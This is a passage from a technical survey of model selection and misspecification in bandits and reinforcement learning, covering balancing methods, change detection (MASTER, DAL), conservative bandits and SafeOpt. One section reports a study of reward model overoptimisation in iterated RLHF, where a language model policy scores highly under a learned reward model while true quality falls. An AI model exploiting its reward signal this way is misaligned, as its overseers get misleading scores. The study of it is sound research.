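| What the analyst supplies | A regret bound for each base learner, at least one of them true | The learning term of the regret bound |
| Changes to the base learners | None | They must learn from weighted observations |
| Factor on $\varepsilon\sqrt d\,T$ | Number of guesses, and a logarithm | A constant |

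For a contextual bandit with an unknown $\varepsilon$, hedging has the better guarantee. Balancing is easier to apply to existing algorithms, and Pacchiano and colleagues use it for problems with states, where they knew of no base learner that could satisfy Corral's conditions. Balancing also identifies which claim failed, but it can reject a claim falsely, whereas Corral's probabilities do neither.

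### Choosing what counts as a state

In reinforcement learning, an action can change the situation the learner faces next. Most algorithms assume that the learner can summarise its history in a state, and that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and the action. A summary with this property is called Markov. If a patient's response to a drug depends on the last two doses, a summary that records only the last dose isn't Markov, and a learner that relies on it may misjudge every treatment plan.

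*Selecting the State-Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (Maillard, Munos and Ryabko, 2013) considers a learner with $J$ candidate summaries. It assumes that at least one is Markov and makes no assumptions about the others. The learner has a single stream of experience with no restarts. It can't sample the candidates one round at a time, as it could the actions of a bandit, because it has to follow a policy for many rounds in a row to find out what that policy earns on average.

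Their algorithm, Best Lower Bound, works in stages that double in length. Each stage of $\tau$ rounds has two phases:

1. For $\tau^{2/3}$ rounds in total, the learner tries each candidate in turn, using a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that treats the candidate as Markov. It records the average reward.
2. For the rest of the stage, it uses the candidate with the highest lower limit on reward, which is the recorded average minus a margin. If the average reward in this phase falls below that limit, the learner drops the candidate until the next stage and moves to the second best.

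In a stage of 262,144 rounds, the first phase takes 4,096 rounds, or 1,024 for each of four candidates. Suppose one candidate has an average reward of 0.60 with a margin of 0.20, and another has an average of 0.55 with a margin of 0.05. The learner picks the second because its lower limit is 0.50, while the first candidate's is 0.40. The margin is proportional to the number of states, so a detailed summary needs a clearly higher average reward to be picked.

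This rule is pessimistic, and the test requires each candidate only to meet its pessimistic reward forecast. A Markov candidate very probably will. A candidate that isn't Markov may meet its forecast too, in which case the rewards are good enough to keep using it. The algorithm never identifies which candidate is Markov. To work out how often a classical test would miss an error, a statistician needs a description of what the data look like when the model is wrong. Maillard and colleagues don't need one, because they measure a miss by the reward lost.

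The regret is of order $T^{2/3}$. Trying the candidates in a stage adds at most $\tau^{2/3}$ to the regret and determines their average rewards to within about $\tau^{-1/3}$. An error of that size over $\tau$ rounds adds another $\tau^{2/3}$. *Optimal Regret Bounds for Selecting the State Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2013) reduces the regret to order $\sqrt{JT}$, which is the best possible growth rate in $T$, with an algorithm called Optimistic Model Selection. For four candidates and a million rounds, this lowers the bound from 10,000 to 2,000, before constants and other factors.

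The constants in the first algorithm are far too large for practical use. With two actions, two states and a 5% error budget, the margin in the example stage would be over 600 on a reward scale from 0 to 1, so no candidate could fail. The learner also doesn't know how long it takes to get from one state to another, so it has to use a guess that rises slowly. With the guess that Maillard and colleagues suggest, their bound contains a constant of up to $2^D$, where $D$ is the longest expected travel time between two states. That is about a million if $D=20$.

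### Estimating the claims from data

Claimed bounds that come from theorems are often much too loose. *Data-Driven Online Model Selection With Regret Guarantees* (Pacchiano, Dann and Gentile, 2023) therefore has the algorithm find the bounds itself. Its first method, D³RB, starts every base learner with the same low claimed bound of $\hat d\sqrt n$ and plays the learner whose claimed bound is currently smallest. It then applies the earlier elimination test to the learner just played. If the learner fails, D³RB treats its claimed bound as too low and doubles its $\hat d$.

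In the example with averages of 0.50 and 0.60, the first base learner fails the test with $\hat d=1$. With 10,000 plays each and widths of 0.02, it would need a coefficient of at least 6 to pass, so its coefficient doubles three times, to 8. Balancing the claims then gives it one round for every 64 the other gets, and in those rounds it can still show that it has improved. A false rejection is therefore much less serious than under elimination, or in Safe-FALCON, where it ends the learning. A second method, ED²RB, estimates the coefficient directly from the gap in average rewards.

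The regret bound for D³RB is of order

$$\bar d_\star M\sqrt T+\bar d_\star^{\,2}\sqrt{MT}.$$

The bound has nearly the same form as before, but $\bar d_\star$ now measures the best base learner's regret in this particular run, including at its worst point so far. D³RB can therefore benefit from a lucky run, which a theorem about average performance doesn't capture. In Foster and Rakhlin's two-action example, a learner that tries each action once permanently discards the better one with probability 1/4. Two independent copies both do so with probability 1/16, so an algorithm that soon favours the luckier copy can have lower expected regret than either copy alone.

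Pacchiano and colleagues demonstrate this with two versions of UCB that differ in how much they explore. Individual runs vary widely, and ED²RB has lower average regret than both versions. They had also considered keeping the older method and giving it several copies of each base learner with different claims, but this performed poorly because there were too many copies to play.

### Experiments with neural networks

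Afshar and Pacchiano (2025), in *Improved Training Mechanism for Reinforcement Learning via Online Model Selection*, test D³RB on systems for which theory offers no useful regret bound. In the first experiment, the base learners were three neural networks of different designs that learned to play Atari video games. The first network had only one convolutional layer, the kind that processes images, and the third had fewer parameters than the second. The second did best when Afshar and Pacchiano trained each network separately. These are the shares of training that D³RB gave to each:

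| Game | First network | Second network (best alone) | Third network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 29% | 43% | 28% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 40% | 41% | 19% |
| Asterix | 29% | 46% | 25% |
| Pong | 21% | 58% | 21% |

D³RB earned about as much reward as the best network trained alone, and it gave that network the largest share of the training in every game. But choosing at random would have given it 33%, and in three of the four games the other two networks together got more than half of the training. In Ms. Pac-Man, the first network got almost as much as the best one.

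Afshar and Pacchiano state a theorem in which each share is exactly proportional to $1/d_i^2$, where $d_i$ is the larger of a fixed minimum and the base learner's actual regret divided by the square root of its number of plays. Their proof supports only an inequality, because D³RB keeps the claims equal only to within a factor of three and estimates the coefficients imprecisely, so the theorem is best read as a rough tendency.

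The second experiment compared six ways of choosing a step size, which controls how far each update moves a network's parameters. Five base learners used the same training algorithm, PPO, with step sizes from 0.01 to 0.000001, on three simulated control tasks. The selection methods included D³RB, ED²RB, Corral, UCB and the 2020 method of balancing with elimination. D³RB and ED²RB earned the most reward. UCB led early, then levelled off because it had settled on a step size that worked well only at the start. It treats each base learner as an action with a fixed average reward, but that average changes as the learner trains.

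D³RB also did far better than the 2020 method. Their tests have the same form, but D³RB estimates the claims from data, while the 2020 method takes them from theory. Afshar and Pacchiano take this result as evidence for using estimated claims. However, the 2020 method also eliminates base learners permanently, while D³RB only plays them less often. A base learner with a small step size may start slowly and do well later, so permanent elimination alone could explain some of the gap. An experiment in which both methods responded to a failed test in the same way would separate the two effects.

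Each curve averages only three runs. That is enough to show that D³RB can find a good configuration within a single training run, and its difference from the 2020 method is large enough that it is unlikely to be chance. But three runs are far too few to estimate how often a test makes an error. The comparison of test types is also reported only as plotted curves, with no figure for how much reward better claims add.

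D³RB can also run several copies of the same learner that differ only in their random starting point. If each copy fails independently with probability $\gamma$, then all $M$ copies fail with probability $\gamma^M$. With $\gamma=1/4$, the probability that all four of four copies fail is about 0.4%. The regret bound grows with $M$, so extra copies make sense mainly when failures are common and severe.

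### Balancing with a prior instead of a test

*Bayesian Online Model Selection* (Afshar, Zhang and Pacchiano, 2026) keeps balancing but drops the misspecification test. Its algorithm, B-MS, starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible mean rewards of all the actions, and updates it with the data from every base learner. In each round, it draws one set of mean rewards at random from the updated distribution. It then calculates the regret each base learner would have had so far if those means were true, and plays the learner with the least regret.

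Suppose that B-MS draws benefits of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.3 for the three doses. A base learner that has given dose 3 to 100 patients has a regret of $100\times0.4=40$. Another that has given dose 2 to 80 patients, and each of the other doses to 10, has a regret of $10\times0.5+10\times0.4=9$. B-MS plays the second, and returns to the first only when the second's regret catches up or a new draw changes the ranking. The data on dose 2 come entirely from the second base learner, but B-MS also uses them to evaluate the first. The earlier methods would compare only the two average rewards.

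Afshar and colleagues prove that regret, averaged over the prior, is at most of order

$$d^\star M\sqrt T+\sqrt{MT},$$

where $d^\star$ is again the regret coefficient of the best base learner. With $d^\star=10$, five base learners and a million rounds, this is about 52,000, compared with 274,000 from the formula for D³RB. The two figures aren't direct rivals. The Bayesian bound holds on average over problems drawn from the prior, and it assumes that the prior is correct. The square in the other formula reflects the worst case, for which Marinov and Zimmert's lower bound applies.

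In one experiment, B-MS used six versions of UCB as base learners, with exploration settings from 0.01 to 10, on problems with five actions and 1,000 rounds. Over 100 runs, B-MS had nearly the same regret as the best version, which used a setting of 1. It also did well with five versions of Thompson sampling on a linear problem with ten features and 15,000 rounds.

Another experiment used an "information lock", in which three actions with poor rewards reveal which of eight others is best. Ordinary Thompson sampling tends not to try these three, because none of them can be the best action. When the base learners included an algorithm that used the three actions to identify the best one, B-MS had lower regret than Thompson sampling over 1,000 rounds, averaged over 60 runs. A learner that selects among whole algorithms can therefore use knowledge that isn't expressed as a reward model.

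The experiments on wrong priors are more relevant to misspecification. The true means of the two actions came from distributions centred on 0 and 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Afshar and colleagues gave B-MS a prior centred on 0 and −0.1 instead, so it initially favoured the wrong action. The noise had a standard deviation of 1, so this prior carried as much weight as 400 observations of each action. Over 5,000 rounds and 500 runs, B-MS recovered if one of its four base learners had the correct prior, but was no longer competitive if they all had wrong priors too. Sharing all the data among the base learners improved the results in every version of the experiment.

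## Is the model wrong, or has the world changed?

So far we have assumed that the true mean rewards are fixed. If they can change, a failed test has two possible causes. The model class may never have contained the true mean rewards, in which case the learner needs another class but can keep all its data. Or the class may be adequate but the rewards have changed. The learner should then keep the class, discard the old data and refit.

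### One set of records, two explanations

Suppose the clinic gave only doses 1 and 3 last year, with average benefits of 0.2 and 0.3. This year it has given only dose 2, with an average benefit of 0.8. A line fitted to last year's records predicts 0.25 for dose 2, so the learner rejects the line.

The benefits may have been 0.2, 0.8 and 0.3 all along, and then no line is right. But they may also have been 0.2, 0.25 and 0.3 last year and 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 this year, perhaps because a milder form of the disease is going around. In that case a line was right in both years. Each remedy works under only one of these explanations:

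| Explanation | Benefits now | Restart, then fit a line to new data on all doses | Fit a parabola to all the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong class | 0.2, 0.8, 0.3 | Picks dose 3, loses 0.5 a round | Picks dose 2, loses nothing |
| Changed world | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | Picks dose 3, loses nothing | Picks dose 2, loses 0.1 a round |

Giving dose 2 to more patients won't distinguish the two explanations, because its benefit rate is 0.8 under both. The learner has to go back to a dose it used last year. Out of ten patients given dose 3, it should expect three to benefit if the model class is wrong and nine if the world has changed. If it concludes that the world has changed when at least seven benefit, and that the class is wrong otherwise, it will be mistaken about 1% of the time in either case.

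Whatever its model class, the learner can detect a change by comparing the rewards from the same action at different times. *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits* (2023) defines a bandit as stationary if the joint distribution of the rewards from a sequence of actions does not depend on when the learner takes them. In a contextual bandit, the learner also has to compare similar patients, since the average reward for dose 3 can rise just because healthier patients receive it.

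To detect a wrong model class, the learner should compare different actions within the same period. The held-out comparison in *Towards Costless Model Selection in Contextual Bandits* does this by fitting both classes to data from a single epoch. A change partway through the epoch needn't distort the comparison, because the policy is fixed and each dose's average therefore mixes old and new benefits in about the same proportions. If benefit is linear in dose both before and after the change, the averages are roughly linear too.

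A test of total reward can't distinguish a wrong model from a changed world. For example, if every dose becomes less effective, Safe-FALCON's rewards fall and it returns permanently to an earlier policy, whose record is now out of date.

### Detecting a change

Most work on this problem concerns bandits without contexts, in which the mean rewards stay constant for $L$ stretches and change abruptly in between. Regret now compares the learner with the best action in each round, so the benchmark moves when the world does. Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs*, combine an ordinary bandit algorithm with a change detector:

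1. At regular intervals, try every action once, so that these forced trials take up a share $\alpha$ of all rounds. In the other rounds, follow the ordinary algorithm.
2. Keep a record of each action's rewards since the last restart.
3. After each reward, split that action's record at every possible point, and compare the average before the split with the average after it.
4. If some split gives a difference too large to be chance, discard all the records and restart the algorithm.

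Step 3 can use a generalised likelihood ratio (GLR) test. For a split with $n_1$ rewards before it and $n_2$ after, and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the statistic is

$$\frac{n_1n_2}{n_1+n_2}\cdot\frac{(\bar r_1-\bar r_2)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

In their simulations, Huang and colleagues use a threshold of $\ln(4n^{3/2}/\delta)$, where $n$ is the length of the record and $\delta$ the error budget. The threshold in their proof is higher.

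To detect a change, the learner needs enough data from before it as well as after it. Suppose the outcomes are yes or no, so $\sigma^2$ is at most 1/4, and $\delta$ is 0.3%. If an action's benefit rises by 0.3 after 1,000 observations, the test typically needs about 110 more to detect the rise. If the same rise comes after only 100, the statistic's average value stays below the threshold however long the learner waits, because the earlier average is too imprecise.

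A good bandit algorithm tries a poor action only about $\log T$ times in $T$ rounds. Without the forced trials, it could therefore take a number of rounds proportional to $T$ to detect that the action has become the best one.

### How the costs add up

Suppose the detector needs $n$ observations of the changed action, and a bad round loses at most one unit. Up to constants, the regret bound has five parts:

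| Source of regret | Bound |
|---|---|
| Learning within each stretch | $L\sqrt{KT/L}=\sqrt{LKT}$ |
| Forced trials | $\alpha T$ |
| Detection delays | $L\cdot nK/\alpha$ |
| False alarms, each with probability $\delta_1$ | $\delta_1KLT$ |
| Late detections, each with probability $\delta_2$ | $\delta_2LT$ |

The delay term follows from the schedule, since the learner tries each action once every $K/\alpha$ rounds and so needs $nK/\alpha$ rounds to collect $n$ observations of each. The last two terms cover the worst case, in which a single error ruins all $T$ rounds. Setting both probabilities to $1/T^2$ makes these terms negligible without a large increase in delay, because $n$ grows only with the logarithm of $1/\delta$.

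This leaves the choice of $\alpha$. Take a million rounds, ten actions, ten changes and $n=50$:

| Share of forced trials | Forced trials | Delays | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 500,000 | 510,000 |
| 7% | 70,000 | 71,400 | 141,400 |
| 20% | 200,000 | 25,000 | 225,000 |

The best share makes the two costs equal, which gives $\alpha=\sqrt{LKn/T}$ and a cost of $\sqrt{LKTn}$ for each. Since $n$ is of order $\log T$, the total regret is of order

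$$\sqrt{LKT\log T}.$$

Huang and colleagues prove a lower bound on regret of order $\sqrt{LKT}$, so not knowing when the changes happen increases the growth rate by at most a logarithmic factor. But the constants can be large. In the example, learning within the stretches contributes only about 10,500 to the regret, while forced trials and delays add more than 13 times as much.

The learner doesn't need to know $L$ in advance. It can keep the same growth rate by raising $\alpha$ after each alarm, in proportion to the square root of the number of stretches so far.

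The guarantee requires changes to be large enough to detect, since $n$ grows with the inverse square of their size. They must also be at least on the order of $\sqrt{T\log T}$ rounds apart, which is about 3,700 rounds when $T$ is one million, ignoring constants.

In simulations with five actions, 100,000 rounds and 2,000 runs, the method still helped when changes came too fast for the theorem to apply. With about ten changes per run, the best version detected 88.5% of them. Combining a GLR test with klUCB, a refinement of UCB, gave a regret of 972, compared with 8,541 for klUCB alone. With more than 3,000 changes, about 32 rounds apart, no version detected more than 5.7% of them, but the same combination still reduced regret from 19,556 to 13,247. When changes were reasonably far apart, the learner missed only about two in a row before detecting another, so a miss was far less harmful than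 the proof assumes. Huang and colleagues report an average detection delay of about 25 rounds, which is surprisingly short given the threshold, but it counts only the changes that the learner caught.

The experiments give weaker support for forced trials. Over ten million rounds, average regret was 20,729 with them and 22,260 without. With only 20 runs and such variable results, this difference is less than one standard error.

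### Looking for changes of different sizes

The uniform schedule treats every possible change alike. AdSwitch, which Auer, Gajane and Ortner introduced in 2019, checks for large changes more often than small ones, because large changes lose more reward per round. According to *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits* (2019), AdSwitch eliminates actions that look worse than the best one, but occasionally picks an eliminated action and a size of change $s$ to look for. It then tries the action about $1/s^2$ times in a row, which is enough to detect a change of that size. If it finds one, it restarts completely.

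In each round of stretch $l$, the learner starts such a check with probability about $s\sqrt{l/(KT)}$. If an eliminated action has become better than the current favourite by $s$, the learner loses $s$ a round and waits about $\sqrt{KT/l}\,/s$ rounds for the right check, so it loses about $\sqrt{KT/l}$ whatever the size of the change. With five actions and 100,000 rounds, the learner waits about 1,770 rounds in the first stretch if the improvement is 0.4 and about 7,070 if it is 0.1, losing about 707 in total in either case. Adding up $\sqrt{KT/l}$ over $L$ stretches gives about $2\sqrt{LKT}$.

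In *Fast Change Identification in Multi-Play Bandits and its Applications in Wireless Networks* (2022), Huang and colleagues point out that AdSwitch has regret of order $\sqrt{LKT\log T}$ without any condition on the number of changes. But they left it out of their experiments because it is slow to compute and had done worse in earlier work than klUCB without change detection.

Some changes don't justify a restart. If the benefit of dose 1 falls from 0.2 to 0.1 while dose 2 stays at 0.8, dose 2 is still the right choice, and the learner is already giving it. *Tracking Most Significant Arm Switches in Bandits* (2021) therefore counts only "significant" shifts and proves that a learner can adapt to an unknown number of them. Huang and colleagues have their learner restart after any detected change, arguing that finding out whether the best action has changed takes about as much data as learning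 again.

### MASTER

AdSwitch works only for a simple bandit. *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (Wei and Luo, 2021) proposes MASTER, which adds change detection to many kinds of learning algorithm, including those for problems with states. The base algorithm has to supply an optimistic estimate of the best achievable reward in each round. In a stationary world, with high probability, this estimate is never too low, and over $t$ rounds it exceeds the rewards by at most $\rho(t)$ on average, where $\rho(t)$ is typically proportional to $1/\sqrt t$.

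MASTER restarts if either of two tests fails. The shortfall test fails if rewards are much lower than the estimates, which detects a decline in the policy the learner is using. This test can miss an improvement in a neglected policy, because the current rewards may still match the estimates. MASTER therefore also starts fresh copies of the base algorithm from time to time. The fresh-copy test fails if one of these copies earns much more than the lowest estimate so far.

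Short copies can detect large changes quickly, but small changes require longer copies. In a block of $2^{20}$ rounds, about a million, MASTER divides the time into 1,024 slots of 1,024 rounds and starts a copy in each slot with probability 1/32. That gives about 32 copies, covering 3% of the block. It does the same for every other power-of-two length, and when copies overlap, it follows the shortest.

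Wei and Luo state a regret bound for MASTER of order $\sqrt{LT}$, ignoring logarithmic and problem-dependent factors. MASTER doesn't need $L$ as an input. For a world that drifts gradually, with changes that add up to $\Delta_{\text{tot}}$, they state an alternative bound of order $\Delta_{\text{tot}}^{1/3}T^{2/3}+\sqrt T$.

MASTER's tests don't distinguish a changed world from a wrong model class, though. The base algorithm's guarantee usually assumes a well-specified class, so the shortfall test could also fail in a clinic where the benefits never change but aren't linear and the learner can only fit a line, in which case MASTER would restart and fit another line.

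### Can MASTER's tests ever fail?

Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, argue that MASTER's tests never detect anything at practical horizons. The thresholds have the form

$$c\,(\log_2T+1)\,\ln(T/\delta)\,\rho(t),$$

with $c=18$ for the shortfall test and $c=54$ for the fresh-copy test. Rewards and estimates both lie between 0 and 1, so their difference can't exceed 1. Even under the most favourable assumptions, with $\rho(T)=1/\sqrt T$ and $\delta$ close to 1, the lowest possible thresholds are:

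| Rounds | Shortfall test | Fresh-copy test |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 11.5 | 34.6 |
| 1 million | 5.2 | 15.6 |
| 80 million | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 1.24 billion | 0.33 | 1.0 |

Gerogiannis and colleagues give 1.24 billion rounds as the minimum for detection. This is correct for the fresh-copy test, but by their own formula the shortfall test could first fail at about 80 million rounds, or about 460 million with a more realistic $\delta=1/T$. For an actual algorithm with two actions, they put the minimum horizon at 143 billion rounds, so the main criticism still holds. They also calculate that MASTER's regret bound exceeds $T$, and so guarantees nothing, up to at least $4\times10^{14}$ rounds.

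They ran MASTER on problems with five actions and horizons of up to 100,000 rounds, with 4,000 runs per setting. In the reported results for 100,000 rounds, it didn't detect a single change, even in runs with more than 3,000. With thresholds above 11, it couldn't have detected any. The simulations are more useful for showing how much the fresh copies hurt performance when the tests don't work. MASTER performed much like an algorithm that restarts at random in 5% of rounds. In the later benchmark by Huang and colleagues, with about ten changes, MASTER's regret was 13,289, compared with 7,563 for plain UCB, which doesn't try to detect changes.

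One reply is that these constants come from a proof, and a practical version could use lower thresholds. Safe-FALCON has the same problem on a smaller scale. The benchmark was also uneven, because Huang and colleagues lowered their own detectors' thresholds below the values in their proof but kept MASTER's original settings. The results therefore don't show that a recalibrated MASTER would fail, but it would need its own evidence because the original theorem wouldn't cover it.

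*Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a recently identified error in MASTER's regret analysis invalidates the published proof. The bound may still hold, but MASTER has no established guarantee until someone repairs the proof, and it doesn't perform well at ordinary horizons.

### Monitoring rewards instead of regret bounds

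*DAL* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2025) extends the modular detector to problems with many actions. It monitors only a small set of actions, chosen so that any change in the reward function would alter the mean reward of at least one of them. For a linear model with $d$ features, $d$ linearly independent actions are enough.

DAL looks for changes in the rewards, whereas MASTER looks for violations of a regret bound. In a stationary world, each monitored action keeps the same mean reward however wrong the model is, so an alarm from DAL is evidence that the world has changed. A learner could check the model class separately by running a misspecification test within each epoch.

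The choice of actions to monitor relies on the model class. Under a straight-line model, doses 1 and 3 are enough, because any change to the line changes its value at one or both of them. But if the benefit of dose 2 alone rises from 0.25 to 0.8, forced trials of doses 1 and 3 will never detect it. If there are few actions, the learner can monitor all of them to catch such changes.

In synthetic tests with 100 actions, 50,000 rounds and 15 runs, DAL had lower regret than every competitor, including when the rewards drifted gradually. It also did best on nine real datasets. In the contextual test, it isn't clear how much the detector could have contributed, because DAL keeps a separate record for each pair of context and action, and with 1,000 contexts and 100 actions there are twice as many pairs as rounds.

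The 2026 version adds a rule that learns which actions to probe, and Gerogiannis and colleagues report that this shortens detection delays. The guarantee still holds only if changes are detectable and well separated. *DARLING* (2026) uses the same detect-and-restart approach in reinforcement learning.

### When the learner shifts its own data

A learner can also make its model out of date by changing its policy. If the clinic moves from giving 98% of patients dose 3 to giving 98% dose 1, its model now has to be accurate mainly for dose 1, even though every dose works as before. The old records are still correct, so the learner should keep them and add data collected under the new policy. If the model class is adequate, repeated refitting can then improve the model where the learner now uses it.

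Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) study this kind of refitting in language models in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model (the policy) is trained to score highly under the reward model. Training moves the policy towards responses unlike those in the original comparisons, and the reward model overrates some of these new responses. The score then keeps rising while true quality falls, which is called overoptimisation. Iterated RLHF collects new comparisons of the latest policy's responses, refits the reward model and trains the policy again.

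Wolf and colleagues used a policy with 410 million parameters and reward models with 70 million or 160 million. A fixed "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human raters. They ran four iterations, each with 6,000 training steps and new comparisons on 1,000 instructions. They repeated most configurations with eight random seeds.

After one iteration, policies that had moved far from their starting point had negative gold scores. After four iterations, the methods that reset the policy at every iteration had positive scores even at that distance. Most of the improvement came in the first three iterations.

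Fitting the reward model to all the comparisons collected so far worked best. Fitting it to a sample from all iterations, the same size as one iteration's data, worked only slightly better than using the latest data alone. Pooling therefore seems to help mostly because it provides more data, rather than because the data come from a variety of policies.

Refitting the reward model alone didn't repair a policy that had already gone wrong. When each iteration continued from the last policy, the average gold score in the third and fourth iterations never rose above zero. Resetting the policy to its original starting point each time was the most reliable choice, although it also discarded any useful training.

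Some overoptimisation remained after four iterations under every design. The gold model never changed, so a change in the world can't be the cause. The reward models may have had too little data or been too small to represent the gold model's preferences. Larger reward models did consistently better, which suggests the model class was at least part of the problem.

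## What happens to safety guarantees when the model is wrong?

If a learner eventually rejects a wrong model, the reward it lost by using that model stays fixed as the rounds go on, so its average regret can still go to zero. But if a safety constraint has to hold in every round, later rounds can't make up for a violation. For example, if a clinic gives one patient a dangerous dose, safe doses for later patients don't undo the harm.

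Suppose a wrong model causes a safety violation with probability 0.02 in each round, and the learner rejects it after 200 rounds. If each of those rounds loses at most one unit of reward, together they add at most 200 to regret, or 0.0002 per round over a million rounds. But the expected number of violations is $200\times0.02=4$, and the probability of at least one is $1-0.98^{200}\approx98\%$.

### Violations before detection

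Let $q$ be the highest probability of a violation in any round in which the learner uses the wrong model. Suppose the test rejects the model within $D$ rounds, except with probability $p_{\text{miss}}$, in which case the learner may keep it for all $T$ rounds. On average, the learner then uses the model for at most $D+p_{\text{miss}}T$ rounds. If the fallback policy has a violation probability of at most $q_0$ a round,

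$$\mathbb E[\text{violations}]\ \le\ q\,(D+p_{\text{miss}}T)+q_0T.$$

The probability of at least one violation is at most the expected number of violations, so the same expression bounds it. As in the regret decomposition for a one-shot test, a miss matters more over a longer horizon. With $p_{\text{miss}}=1\%$ and a million rounds, misses add 200 expected violations to the 4 from the delay.

Even with a test that never misses and a perfectly safe fallback, the learner in this example would have to reject the model within two rounds to keep the probability of any violation below 5%. A test that relies on violations can't do this reliably. Suppose the model predicts a violation probability of 0.1%, and a betting test uses 2% as its alternative. Each violation multiplies the test's fortune by 20, and each safe round reduces it by about 2%. The fortune can't reach the rejection threshold of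 20 before the first violation, so the test can't reject the model in time to prevent that violation.

A learner that has to avoid every violation therefore needs evidence that arrives before a failure, or a safety rule that doesn't depend on the suspect model.

### Keeping total reward above a baseline

A constraint on total reward is easier to meet, because the learner can build up a surplus before it takes risks. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, use the example of a company that wants to experiment with its website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point. (Safe-FALCON has no constraint of this kind. The "safe" in its name refers to keeping reward high.)

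One action is the default, and the company knows its mean reward $\mu_0$ from long use. After every round $t$, the mean rewards of the actions taken so far must add up to at least $(1-\alpha)\mu_0t$, where $\alpha$ is the share of the default's reward that the company is willing to lose. The learner's budget is the amount by which the total exceeds this minimum, and each round on the default adds $\alpha\mu_0$ to the budget.

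Conservative UCB first picks the action with the highest plausible reward, as UCB does. It then calculates the lowest plausible budget after taking that action. If this isn't negative, it takes the action. Otherwise, it takes the default. An untried action counts as having a reward of zero in this calculation, so with $\alpha=10\%$ the learner has to take the default nine times before it can try anything else.

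If we ignore logarithms and constants, the constraint adds $K/(\alpha\mu_0)$ to the usual regret bound of $\sqrt{KT}$. With four alternatives, $\mu_0=0.5$, $\alpha=0.1$ and a million rounds, the bound rises from 2,000 to 2,080. A simpler method plays the default until the surplus covers everything the learner might lose later, and its regret can be about 40,000. Wu and colleagues also prove a lower bound that matches their upper bound up to a logarithmic factor.

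Conservative UCB estimates each action's reward from that action's own results. It has no reward model linking the actions, so an error in such a model can't break its constraint, although a change in the mean rewards could. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) imposes a similar constraint but estimates rewards with a linear model, so the constraint can be violated if that model is wrong.

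Suppose the three doses have true benefits of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.7, the default is dose 3, and some patients can't take dose 1. A line fitted to plenty of data on doses 1 and 3 predicts 0.75 for dose 2, so the learner gives these patients dose 2. With $\alpha=10\%$, the required minimum is 0.63 per patient. For each patient on dose 2, the learner adds about 0.12 to its estimated budget, while the true budget falls by 0.43. Knowing the default's reward precisely doesn't prevent this, because data on dose 3 alone don't determine the line's slope.

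Wu and colleagues also give a version that makes no assumption about how the alternatives' rewards are generated. Any bandit algorithm may choose the action, as long as the rewards received so far would satisfy the constraint even if the next reward were zero. Otherwise, the learner takes the default. This check guarantees the constraint without relying on a model, so if the algorithm choosing the actions uses a wrong model, such as a straight line, only its regret can get worse.

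This argument requires the default to give the same known reward every time. In the clinic, the benefit of the default dose is known only on average, so a chance run of poor results on that dose could violate a constraint on actual outcomes. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) also constrains the rewards the learner actually receives and assumes a constant reward for the default.

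A constraint on total reward still allows a lot of harm in a short time. In the numerical example, a learner that has played the default for 90,000 rounds has a budget of 4,500, which is enough for 10,000 rounds in a row with no reward. That risk might be acceptable for a company's revenue, but not for the safety of a clinic's patients.

### Certifying each trial in advance

SafeOpt, a 2015 algorithm, is designed for problems in which every trial must be safe, such as tuning a robot's controller. A setting $x$ is safe if its unknown value $f(x)$ is at least a threshold $h$. The algorithm starts with a few settings known to be safe and gradually certifies others.

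Its model is a Gaussian process, which provides a predicted value $\mu_t(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_t(x)$ for every setting. These depend on a kernel, a formula for how closely related the values at two settings are. SafeOpt draws a confidence band of $\mu_t(x)\pm w_t\sigma_t(x)$. It certifies a setting $x$ if some setting $x'$ that it has already certified satisfies

$$\mu_t(x')-w_t\,\sigma_t(x')-L\,|x-x'|\ \ge\ h,$$

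where the Lipschitz constant $L$ is the fastest rate at which $f$ can change.

The multiplier $w_t$ is a noise term plus a number $B$, which must be an upper bound on the norm of $f$. The norm measures how rough a function is relative to the kernel. If $B$ is valid and the kernel is right, the probability of ever trying an unsafe setting is at most the error budget $\delta$. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extends the method to several constraints under the same kind of assumption.

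Fiedler, Menn and colleagues point out in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) that all the implementations they know of replace the theoretical $w_t$ with a convenient constant such as 2, 3 or 4, which invalidates the guarantee. They tested the consequences on 100 random functions with a norm of 10, using 10,000 runs of 20 trials each per function. Performance in the table is the learner's final value as a share of the distance from the safety threshold to the best possible value.

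| Safety rule | Runs that never got started | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, $w_t=2$ | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, $B=2.5$ (too low) | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, $B=10$ (correct) | 30.4% | 0 | 0 | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, $B=20$ (too high) | 68.3% | 0 | 0 | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0 | 0 | 90.9% |

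The error budget was 1%. With $B=2.5$, the average violation rate was below that, but the guarantee is supposed to hold for every function, and on the worst one it failed in 13.4% of runs. A misspecification test would have little chance of helping with so few trials per run. Raising $B$ to be cautious isn't a good solution either, because it widens the band so much that the learner often can't certify anything new. This happened in 30% of runs even with the correct $B$.

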